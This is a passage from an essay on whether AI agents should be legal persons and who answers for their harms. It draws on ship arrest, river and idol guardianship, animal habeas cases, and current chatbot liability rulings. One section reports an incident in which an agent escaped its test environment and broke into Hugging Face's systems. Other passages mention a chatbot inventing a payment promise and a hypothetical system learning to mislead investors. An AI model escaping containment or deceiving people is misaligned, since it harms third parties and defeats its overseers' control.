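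The agent would also be hard to identify. A ship has one hull and a registration number that stays with it when its name or owner changes. The furniture maker could run twenty copies of its agent at once, or switch to a different model overnight. Without some system for identifying agents, the sawmill might not be able to show which copy placed the order or whether that copy still exists.

A court could require the company hosting the agent to switch it off. That might prevent another bad order, but it would raise no money, and the furniture maker could start a new copy elsewhere within minutes. Arrest works on shipowners because a ship is hard to replace and they lose money every day it sits in port. Few businesses would post security to free a program they could copy for almost nothing.

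Software built into a machine is a partial exception. A court could seize and sell a self-driving lorry, although the lorry might be worth much less than the harm it caused. Lawmakers could also give a software agent some value by requiring its deployer to fund an account for it or buy insurance. But the sawmill could recover its losses from the account or policy just as well if the furniture maker were the defendant.

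*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* applies the comparison with ships to agents that have no owner to sue, where it is more useful. If such an agent kept money in a bank, a court could freeze the account without knowing who had set the agent up, much as the court in *The Meteor* did not need to know who owned the vessel. If the agent held cryptocurrency and no human had the key, the court might be able to see the money on a public ledger but have no way to take it.

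## How rivers, idols and animals come before a court

Rivers, idols and animals usually come before a court because somebody wants to protect them, whereas most lawsuits involving ships and companies are about money owed. Rivers, idols and animals cannot instruct a lawyer, so legal systems borrow guardianship from family law. The law names a holder of rights and a human who speaks for it. Mari, the infant in Kurki's example, can own a house and sue through a guardian.

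### Christopher Stone's polluted stream

The American law professor Christopher Stone made the best-known argument for extending guardianship to nature. In *Should Trees Have Standing?*, Stone (1972) proposed legal rights for forests, rivers and oceans. He pointed out that people could still cut down trees that had rights, just as governments can execute human beings, who also have rights.

In Stone's account, a thing can hold legal rights only if a public body is prepared to review actions that threaten it. It must also be able to start a legal case, the court must take its injury into account, and the remedy must benefit it. Stone compares two imaginary societies that permit slavery but discourage beatings through lawsuits. In the first, a master can sue a stranger who beats a slave, and the court awards the master the slave's lost market value. The slave holds rights only in the second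 society, where the slave can sue, the court measures the slave's pain and suffering, and the slave keeps the money.

Under American common law, a stream could not sue, just as a slave could not. Suppose a factory does $10,000 of damage to a stream each year, but the downstream landowners who sue have lost only $3,000 in total. The factory can pay them the $3,000 and keep polluting, and none of the money has to be spent on restocking the fish. The landowners might instead win an order against the pollution and then accept payment not to enforce it. Or they might never sue, because each has lost too little or because they depend on the factory for their living.

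Stone proposed letting a friend of the stream, such as an environmental group, ask a court to appoint it as guardian. Courts already appointed guardians for adults who could no longer manage their own affairs. The guardian could inspect the stream, sue in its name and speak for it at public hearings. If the guardian lost, the result would bind the stream, so the same campaigners could not form a new committee and bring the case again.

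One objection is that nobody knows what a stream wants. Stone replied that a person can tell when a lawn needs water more easily than the Attorney General can judge what the United States wants. His reply is persuasive for a dry lawn, but less so when ecologists disagree about what a healthy river looks like, for instance about whether to remove an old dam that has created a wetland.

Stone also saw that guardians would need supervision, because a stream has no human beneficiaries with a personal interest in checking their work, and suggested that attorneys general could provide it, as they do for charities. Another difficulty was deciding where the protected thing ends. If a stream's guardian sued a polluter and lost, the guardian of the whole river might then sue the same polluter. A footnote in the article mentions "humanoids, computers, and so forth" as other things to which the analysis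 might apply.

When Stone wrote, the US Supreme Court was considering whether the Sierra Club, a conservation group, could challenge a Disney resort planned for the Mineral King Valley in California. The court held that the club lacked standing. Justice Douglas dissented, citing Stone and arguing that the valley itself should be able to sue, as the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor recounts.

### A family idol in Calcutta

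Courts in India had long used a version of Stone's arrangement. Shaw (1925) described it in *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick*, a case before the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for British India. He wrote that a Hindu idol was a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued. A person called the shebait managed the idol's affairs, with powers like those of someone managing an infant heir's estate.

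Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy resident of Calcutta, consecrated the idol in his house before he died in 1846. In 1888 his adopted son, Jadulal, dedicated a building to its use. The deed barred anyone from removing the idol unless the family gave it another building worth at least as much. Jadulal's three sons later took turns conducting the worship for a year each. When Pramatha's turn came in 1917, he wanted to move the idol to his own house, as he had done before. His brother Pradyumna objected, relying on the deed.

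At an earlier stage, a lawyer had argued that the idols belonged to Jadulal outright and that he could have thrown them into the river. The Privy Council rejected this. The family could give property to the idol, but the idol was not property that its shebait, or custodian, could destroy. The judges also held that the idol's will about where it should live "must be respected", with the shebait expressing that will on its behalf.

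This created a conflict of interest, because Pramatha wanted to move the idol and, during his turn, was also the person entitled to say what the idol wanted. The judges noticed that each brother was arguing for his own rights and that nobody in the case represented the idol. They sent the dispute back to Calcutta and called for a "disinterested next friend", an independent person who would conduct the case for the idol. They also wanted the women of the family to take part, because they had a right to worship the idol even though the family had excluded them from managing it.

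The judgment confirms that people can sue an idol, but nobody in this case accused the idol of causing harm. An idol with a large endowment, such as this family's, might well be able to pay a claim. Mutty Lal's widow had left the idol about 100,000 rupees.

### New Zealand's Whanganui River

The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* is a much more detailed example. According to Kelly (2020), it made the Whanganui the first river in the world to gain legal personhood. The Act settled long-standing Māori claims over how the Crown, New Zealand's government, had gained control of the river. The Crown's actions included diverting the headwaters for hydroelectric power, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*.

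The legal person, Te Awa Tupua, is the whole river from the mountains to the sea, including its "physical and metaphysical elements". It has all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person, but it acts through an office called Te Pou Tupua, which the Act describes as its "human face". Two people hold this office for three-year terms. The Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other. They must act in the river's interests, and their nominators can agree to remove them.

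Te Awa Tupua now owns the parts of the riverbed that used to belong to the Crown, with exceptions such as roads and railways. It does not own the water or the fish. Companies do not need its consent to take water from the river or dam it, and permits that existed before the Act remain valid. Officials making decisions under various planning and environmental laws must take its status into account, and its guardians can take part in the proceedings. This gives it more influence over decisions about the river than it had before 2017, but no general veto.

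If Te Pou Tupua mismanaged a stretch of the riverbed and damaged a neighbour's jetty, the neighbour could make a claim against Te Awa Tupua but might struggle to collect. The two guardians are not personally liable if they acted in good faith within their powers. The riverbed is valuable, but the Act prohibits selling or mortgaging the parts that came from the Crown. Te Awa Tupua also has a fund, but its purpose is to support the river's health, and the guardians must distribute the Crown's contribution through competitive grants. They have more freedom with donations and investment income, which they can use for the costs of their work.

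If Te Pou Tupua could not pay, it would have to notify two government ministers and the trustees of a Māori trust that supports it. They could agree to help, but the Act does not require them to. The government set up the arrangement, so it would probably be reluctant to leave the neighbour unpaid. Even so, payment is not guaranteed, although the statute is detailed and provides a fund and a named guardian.

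The Act has more careful rules for harm that began before the transfer. If the Crown contaminated a site while it owned the riverbed, Te Awa Tupua is not liable for cleaning it up, and the Crown keeps any liability it already had. The same applies to old structures and to activities that already had permission. The Crown therefore could not escape its existing liabilities by giving the land to a new legal person. A statute that created legal status for AI agents could include a similar rule for developers.

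The Act appears to leave one gap in liability. Te Awa Tupua is not liable for public access to the river or for navigation, and neither is on the list of liabilities that the Crown keeps. A boat owner complaining of a hazard in the channel might struggle to find anyone to sue as the riverbed's owner. Parliament has amended the Act several times, most recently in July 2026, but has left the rules on guardians and liabilities essentially unchanged.

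### Who pays when the Ganges floods?

In March 2017, the month the New Zealand Act became law, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna legal persons. The judges drew on the law about idols and appointed state officials as the rivers' guardians. The state government appealed, asking among other things who would have to pay if a river flooded and the victims sued. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

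The state's question was reasonable. The Ganges floods regularly and can do enormous damage. Victims might have sued the officials, the state or the river itself, but the High Court had not given the river a fund to pay them from. A court can declare something a person in a single judgment, but working out its assets and debts usually takes legislation, as it did in New Zealand.

Spain also used legislation to make the Mar Menor, a polluted saltwater lagoon in the south-east of the country, a legal person. The 2022 law allows anyone to go to court on the lagoon's behalf, so it does not have to depend on one guardian's energy or honesty. However, allowing anyone to sue could bring back the repeated lawsuits that Stone hoped a guardian would prevent. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2024 after the Vox party challenged it.

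### Whales, a monkey and a dog

Some people acting on behalf of animals in American courts have claimed that a particular statute gives the animal standing to sue. Others have asked the court to recognize the animal as a person with a right to liberty.

In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises over the US Navy's use of sonar. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that animals have many legal rights, because federal and state laws protect them. It also accepted that Congress could allow animals to sue, but found that none of the statutes the lawyer relied on did so. The court dismissed its own 1988 statement that an endangered Hawaiian bird had "legal status" as a rhetorical flourish.

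The Ninth Circuit applied this approach again in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). Naruto, a macaque, had taken photographs of himself with a photographer's camera, and an animal rights group sued for infringement of his copyright. The court held that the Copyright Act did not authorise animals to sue. In 2009 another federal appeals court had rejected a disability discrimination claim against Burger King whose plaintiffs included a dog called Lady Brown Dog.

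In these decisions, the judges looked for a clear decision by legislators to let animals sue. The outcome did not depend on how intelligent the animals were, or on whether they were persons in general. An AI system trying to sue in its own name would presumably face the same test.

### Elephants and the right to liberty

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, asks courts to free chimpanzees and elephants through habeas corpus, a court order that releases someone from unlawful detention. Its best-known client was Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for more than 40 years. The group accepted that the zoo complied with animal welfare laws but argued that such an intelligent and self-directed animal had a right to liberty.

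New York's highest court rejected the habeas corpus application for Happy the elephant by five votes to two (King, 2022, *Happy the elephant loses legal bid for human rights*). DiFiore (2022) wrote for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* that habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human, whatever their intelligence. The Nonhuman Rights Project was also asking only to move Happy to a sanctuary, whereas habeas corpus in New York generally leads to immediate release. The majority worried about the consequences for farming, medical research and pet ownership, and saw no clear way to extend habeas corpus to elephants without deciding the same question for dogs, pigs and chickens.

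In his dissent, Judge Wilson noted that English and American judges had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law regarded as property, including eight people whom a Virginia slaveholder brought through New York in the 1850s. He therefore argued that it did not matter that Happy was property or that no statute prohibited her confinement. The majority found the comparison with slavery "odious". The other dissenter, Judge Rivera, called Happy's captivity "an affront to a civilized society", as E&E News reported.

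In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court reached the same result for five elderly African elephants. Colorado's habeas statute covers "any person", which the court took to mean a human being. It reasoned that legislators would have made such a large change explicit if they had wanted to include animals. The court noted that no American court had ever recognised an animal as a legal person, and it later refused to rehear the case.

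Colorado's general definition of "person", which applies across state statutes unless the context requires otherwise, includes companies, trusts and any "other legal entity". The court still limited the habeas statute to human beings. But if legislators gave AI agents legal status, the agents might count as persons under many other Colorado statutes that nobody had reviewed with them in mind.

Some Latin American courts have ruled in favour of animals. In Argentina, a Buenos Aires judge recognised an orangutan called Sandra as a holder of rights in 2015. The next year a judge in Mendoza granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee called Cecilia and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, an outcome similar to the one Happy's lawyers later sought. In 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court held that the rights of nature in the country's constitution extend to individual wild animals. The case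 concerned Estrellita, a woolly monkey who had already died. In the United States, by contrast, some states have passed laws denying personhood to rivers, animals and AI systems together.

### Do rights require duties?

The New York majority also argued, as a lower court had in the 2014 chimpanzee case, that legal personhood is often connected with the ability to bear duties. Animals cannot obey the law or answer for breaking it, individually or as a group. Because companies can, DiFiore saw no inconsistency in treating a company but not an elephant as a person.

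Wilson replied that this confuses the ability to give rights with the ability to hold them. Humans can give elephants rights even though elephants cannot do the same for humans. Young children and some profoundly disabled adults have rights, although they cannot bear legal duties. Federal law punishes people who capture or kill bald eagles. Wilson regarded this duty on humans as a right held by the eagles, although eagles owe no duties in return.

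One possible answer is that children belong to a species whose members can generally bear duties. Wilson thought this answer was inconsistent with its own premises. If rights come from a social contract, in which people accept duties in exchange for protection, some members of a species cannot accept it for the others without their consent.

Wilson's argument on this point seems stronger. That does not mean Happy should have won, because the majority had other reasons for ruling against her. Wilson also treated whether courts or legislatures should grant new rights as a separate question.

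The argument that legal persons must be able to bear duties is much weaker against AI agents than against elephants. An elephant cannot follow a contract, but an AI purchasing agent might be able to, and a statute could make it liable for breaking one. A judge who accepted the New York majority's reasoning could therefore deny personhood to Happy the elephant and still grant it to the agent.

### When the protected entity does the harm

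DiFiore described companies as "legal constructs through which human beings act". People set them up to trade and borrow, so company law has detailed rules about who pays their debts. The legal status of a river, an idol or an animal mainly protects it from harm. If Happy had escaped and crushed a parked car, the car's owner would have sought compensation from the zoo. A right to live in a sanctuary would not by itself have changed that.

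Proposals for AI personhood mostly concern harm that AI systems do to others, so cases about rivers and elephants provide little evidence on whether the victims would be paid. The cases are more useful for deciding who should speak for an entity that cannot speak for itself, or whose statements a court has no reason to trust.

A developer knows its AI agent best, which may be a reason to make it the agent's guardian. The trial judge in the Colorado case reasoned similarly, finding that the Nonhuman Rights Project had not shown that it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the elephants. But if the sawmill sued both the agent and the developer, and the agent alone had to pay any damages awarded against it, the developer could protect itself by having the agent accept all the blame. An independent representative, like the one the Privy Council wanted for the idol, would make this harder.

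New Zealand protects the two people who speak for the Whanganui River from personal liability if they act in good faith. This is sensible, because few people would take the job if they might have to pay the river's debts, and they do not own the river or profit from it. A developer, however, may control its agent and earn money from everything it does. If a statute gave the developer the same protection merely for being the agent's guardian, the sawmill might have nobody to sue except the agent.

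## Who answers for an AI agent under present law

Anyone harmed by an AI agent today has to find a human or a company to sue, because the agent has no legal duties and no money. Lawyers connect the agent to that defendant through attribution, which treats one party's act, or a machine's output, as the act of another. If a furniture maker's agent orders 90,000 boards, attribution makes the order the furniture maker's own, but whether the furniture maker must pay depends on contract law, negligence and the other kinds of liability.

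### Why software is not an agent in law

The term "AI agent" is misleading because, in law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. For example, a sales manager who signs contracts for a company is its agent. The main American summary of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. Both the agent and the principal must be persons who can hold rights and owe obligations. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains that a computer program therefore cannot be either one. It is an "instrumentality" of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

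A program's user can be more exposed to liability than an employer. An employer is generally not vicariously liable for a wrong an employee commits on a "frolic", meaning outside the scope of the job. DeMott sees no similar exception for a program that malfunctions, even if neither its designer nor its user anticipated the malfunction.

A dispute over scrap railcars illustrates the difference. Albert Arillotta used an email address at Recovery Express, where he had no formal position, to buy old railcars from CSX Transportation. He dismantled and removed the cars, but his cheque for about $115,757 bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express and lost. The court held in 2006 that an email address alone did not give CSX a reasonable basis for believing Arillotta could buy railcars for the company. If Recovery Express's own purchasing software had placed the order, the company would probably have had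 no such defence, because the order would have counted as its own.

Making AI agents legal persons could therefore weaken the sawmill's position. The furniture maker could argue that it had authorised its agent to buy only 900 boards. The sawmill would then have to show that the furniture maker had given it reason to believe the agent was authorised to order 90,000. Under present law, the furniture maker has no separate person to blame for exceeding its instructions.

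American statutes on electronic commerce also treat automated programs as tools, although they call them "electronic agents". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can act "without review or action by an individual". DeMott notes that the Act's definition of a person does not include electronic agents, and that the official commentary describes them as tools. The federal statute on electronic signatures is similar.

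### Orders that nobody expected

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality".

Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide lists factors that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. In the sawmill's case, all three point to the furniture maker. The developer does not become the buyer merely because it runs the model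 on its own computers, although the furniture maker may have a separate claim against the developer.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, limits this rule. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose the furniture maker had bought 900 boards from the sawmill every spring for ten years. The sawmill should probably have questioned an order a hundred times larger. But the furniture maker could perhaps have expected the error, since businesses know that AI systems make mistakes. If both conditions held, the sawmill could not enforce the order, even though the law attributed it to the furniture maker.

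Under Article 10, a business that breaks a legal rule cannot escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise. UNCITRAL left the amount of any liability, and most questions about who bears it, to each country's existing law.

The Model Law may influence practice in Europe. *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to build the Model Law into EU law or rely on softer measures such as voluntary contract terms. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, has since been working on such terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft circulated in May 2026 that the institute had not yet approved.

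### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot concerned a refund of less than C$900. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its message linked to a page that excluded applications after the trip.

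Moffatt bought one-way tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38. An employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November and spent the next few months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the refund.

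Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission".

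The phrase about a separate legal entity was Rivers's summary of what Air Canada's argument implied, but people often quote it as the airline's own words. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of a liability bill, reproduces a BBC article that makes this mistake.

Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that Air Canada had been negligent, because it owed its customers a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate and had not done so. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

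The Air Canada decision is a weak precedent. An employee rather than a lawyer represented the airline, and the airline relied on contract terms it did not produce. But the result seems right, and it would probably have been the same if the chatbot had been a legal person, because companies are ordinarily liable for what their human staff tell customers in the course of their work. To escape liability, Air Canada would have needed a rule that made the chatbot solely responsible, and personhood alone would not create that rule.

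### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for a company whose chatbot had also given a user false information. The user, surnamed Liang, had asked the general-purpose AI app about a university in June 2025. The Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报 reported in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) that the app gave wrong information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang objected, the app repeated the error and generated an offer to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was incorrect. After Liang showed it the university's admissions information, the app acknowledged the mistake and suggested suing in that same court.

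Liang did so, claiming 9,999 yuan. The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- The AI was not a legal subject, so it could not act as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model to set or communicate an intention to pay.
- Ordinary understanding and business practice did not give Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
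- The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model produced.

Liang also lost the claim that the false information was a civil wrong. The court held that the company would be liable only if it had been at fault, and found that it had not been, because it had displayed warnings that the app could be wrong and had used standard methods to improve accuracy, including software that retrieves relevant documents before the model answers. Liang had not proved any loss, and the error had not materially affected Liang's decision about where to apply. Neither side appealed.

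Two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons based CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) on the court's summary, because the judgment was not publicly available. They report that the court would expect more of services such as healthcare and counselling.

The court's first reason helped the company because the AI was not a person. If a human help-desk employee had promised Liang the money, Liang could at least have argued that the employee seemed to have authority to make the promise, but Liang could not make that argument about software with no legal status. Denying personhood can therefore protect a company unless the law also attributes the software's output to someone. American and UNCITRAL rules do this when a business uses software to make contracts.

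The company would probably have won this case anyway. Few people would think that a help desk employee could promise 100,000 yuan over a mistake about a campus, and Liang had lost nothing. Air Canada had also put its chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about its own services, whereas Liang was asking a general information tool about an unrelated university. The reasoning would be more worrying if it were applied to a shop that used an AI agent to sell its goods and then refused to honour the agent's prices.

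The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler has tested AI's legal status by seeking rights for the output of his AI systems. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that an inventor must be a human being (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023 and also rejected Thaler's argument that he could patent an invention because he owned the machine that had produced it. In 2025 another US appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture for which Thaler had named an AI system as the sole author. The courts based these decisions on the wording of patent and copyright statutes, so they reveal little about liability. But they do show that owning an AI system doesn't entitle someone to its inventions, even though it can make them responsible for its errors.

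### What English law can attribute

Attribution is simplest when the only legal question is whose act it was. Negligence is harder because it also requires carelessness and foreseeable harm. The Law Commission's 2025 paper describes a hypothetical household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The robot's makers had tested it thoroughly without it ever hurting anyone, and nobody can explain what went wrong.

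The makers might argue that the injury was unforeseeable. The Commission is sceptical, since English law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how an accident will happen. A robot that moves around a home poses an obvious risk of hurting a child, even if that risk is very small. But the makers could still win by showing that they had taken all reasonable precautions.

It can also be hard to decide which company owed the victim a duty. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that helps a hospital diagnose patients. One company built the underlying model, another adapted it and a third prepared the medical data. The hospital almost certainly owes its patients a duty of care, but it may have used the system exactly as intended. It is less clear whether the other companies owe the patients a duty. Courts have dealt with long supply chains before. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932),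 a Scottish case that English courts also follow, a woman who said she had found a snail in her ginger beer could sue the manufacturer rather than the café.

Rules that depend on what someone knew or intended are even harder to apply. In another of the Commission's examples, an investment company lets an AI system write to investors without checking its messages. The system learns that false statements attract more money. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is a crime in Britain, but the system cannot commit a crime and no employee knew what it was writing. The company might be guilty of recklessness, but only if it knew of the risk and acted unreasonably in taking it.

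UNCITRAL considered a rule for deciding what an automated system's user knows or intends, but left the matter to judges. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat a system's goals as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight and its safety features as evidence of care, and then trace these back to the people who built or used it. They oppose making AI a legal person. Their method could help a court that had good technical records, but a system's apparent goals may not reveal much about what its developer intended, as with the investment company, which had presumably asked for more sales, not for fraud.

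The Law Commission discussed giving AI systems legal personality but did not recommend any reforms. According to Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, the commission's arguments in favour included filling gaps in liability and encouraging innovation by giving developers some separation from liability. These two aims conflict, because the more an AI system's separate legal personality protects developers, the more victims depend on the system's own assets for compensation.

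The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in July 2026 that English law could already resolve most disputes about AI harm. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a business cannot avoid responsibility for false information simply because a chatbot produced it. An English court would therefore probably have decided Moffatt's case in a similar way. The taskforce also thought that developers of general-purpose models would not usually be liable for harms further down the supply chain that they could not have foreseen. This makes the deployer the main defendant, which is a problem for a victim if the deployer is small and the developer is rich.

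Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement expanded on non-delegable duties, which a business cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else, however carefully it chooses them. These duties could matter for AI because nobody is vicariously liable for a machine. A hospital that owed a patient such a duty would not necessarily escape liability by showing that it had chosen a reputable diagnostic system. But the duties exist only in certain relationships and would not normally cover the sawmill's dealings with the furniture maker. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the taskforce's statement does not bind courts, so judges may disagree with any of this.

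### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has passed a law against the argument that Rivers understood Air Canada to be making. The governor signed the law, Assembly Bill 316, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

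The law was mainly a precaution. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, written before the bill passed, found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. It also quoted the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that legal personhood for AI might let those who profited from the technology escape liability.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as barring all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators responded in September 2025 with amendments that, according to the California Senate (2025), clarified which defences and evidence remained available. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or that it was foreseeable, and can present evidence that another "person or entity" was partly at fault.

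These exceptions are reasonable, but they limit what the law achieves. If the sawmill sued in California, the developer could not argue that the purchasing agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen an order for 90,000 boards, which in practice might be much the same argument. The sawmill would still have to prove every part of its claim. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said the bill did not make a victim's case any easier to prove.

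If California or another state made AI agents legal persons, a developer might use the exception for other persons to present evidence that the agent, as a separate "person or entity", was partly at fault. The sawmill could reply, with good reason, that the developer was still blaming the AI, which the ban on the autonomy defence forbids. But legislators wrote the section when AI systems had no legal status, so a new statute would need to make clear which rule took priority.

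### Product or service?

The Hangzhou court classified the chatbot as a service, so Liang had to prove that the company was at fault. The court reasoned partly that the chatbot had no specific purpose against which to set a reasonable quality standard. It also thought that stricter liability might hold back the industry. If the court had classified the chatbot as a product, Liang would not have needed to prove fault, but the lack of any loss would still have been a problem.

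American courts have not settled who answers for an AI agent. The leading example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users converse with fictional characters. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the lawsuit, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of it to proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. She ruled that product liability was not available for complaints about the ideas the characters expressed.

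That distinction may be hard to apply to a chatbot, because its design largely determines what it writes. Conway's ruling was also preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed it. The European Union has chosen to treat software as a product, and some American model bills would do the same for AI.

Whether the law classifies an AI agent as a product can matter more to a victim than whether the agent is a legal person. An agent's autonomy tends to help the defendant in a negligence case, because unpredictable behaviour is harder to foresee, but in a product liability case the same unpredictability may be evidence of a defect. A developer facing a product liability claim could use AI personhood in its defence by arguing that a legal person cannot also be its product.

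### An agent that broke out of its test

Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* describes an incident that OpenAI reportedly disclosed in July 2026. Without direct human instruction, one of its agents had escaped from a controlled test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Attribution was easy in this case because OpenAI had built the agent and was apparently also running it. If the furniture maker's purchasing agent had broken into another company's systems, that company would have had to question both the furniture maker and the developer. The furniture maker could have blamed the model, while the developer pointed to the instructions the agent was given.

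## Where existing liability rules may leave victims unpaid

If the furniture maker blames the model and the developer blames the instructions, a court may decide that neither has to pay. Some supporters of AI personhood call this a responsibility gap and want to fill it by making the AI agent a legal person. The term covers several problems, only some of which leave victims uncompensated.

### Machines that learn on the job

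The term comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. Matthias starts from the idea that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets these conditions. A person who burns down the house with a candle is responsible, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

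Matthias argues that nobody can fairly answer for some of the harm done by machines that keep learning after they are sold. In one example, an office lift that adjusts itself to how people move around the building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also could not have removed every such error in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which seems unrealistic, or accept that some harm will have nobody to answer for it.

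This argument rests on the assumption that if nobody could predict an error, nobody could control the risk of it. Although the lift's maker could not know which executive would be stranded, it could know that a lift that experiments would eventually strand someone, and it could have capped waiting times at five minutes. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

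Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, loses control and injures a cyclist. Despite losing control, the driver is responsible for knowingly taking the risk. Lauwaert and Oimann think that people who use self-driving cars or autonomous weapons are in much the same position. They accept that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

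### Blame and compensation

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four gaps:

- *Culpability.* Nobody deserves blame for an avoidable accident, because no individual could have predicted or prevented it.
- *Moral accountability.* People cannot explain their own decisions, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic system that the doctor does not understand.
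- *Public accountability.* Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote its software.
- *Active responsibility.* Engineers, managers or users do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

Whether a victim is compensated is a separate question from whether anyone is to blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, as Mukherjee and Chang recount, but Uber settled with the victim's family within weeks of the crash. Conversely, if a developer ignores repeated warnings and then goes bankrupt, the victim can get nothing even though the developer is clearly to blame.

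In an example from Matthias's own paper, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, so society absorbs the cost. Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread such costs.

Several philosophers doubt that AI creates a special gap even in blame. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and finds an "abundance" of responsible people. Kiener starts with a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame but owes the parents an explanation, and walking away would be callous. Kiener thinks the engineers, testers and users behind a self-driving lorry would all owe one too.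 Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that gaps exist but argues that they are sometimes welcome.

These are good replies to Matthias on blame, but they do not settle who should pay. Kiener distinguishes owing an explanation from strict liability, and a victim who receives sincere explanations may still not be compensated for a year's lost wages.

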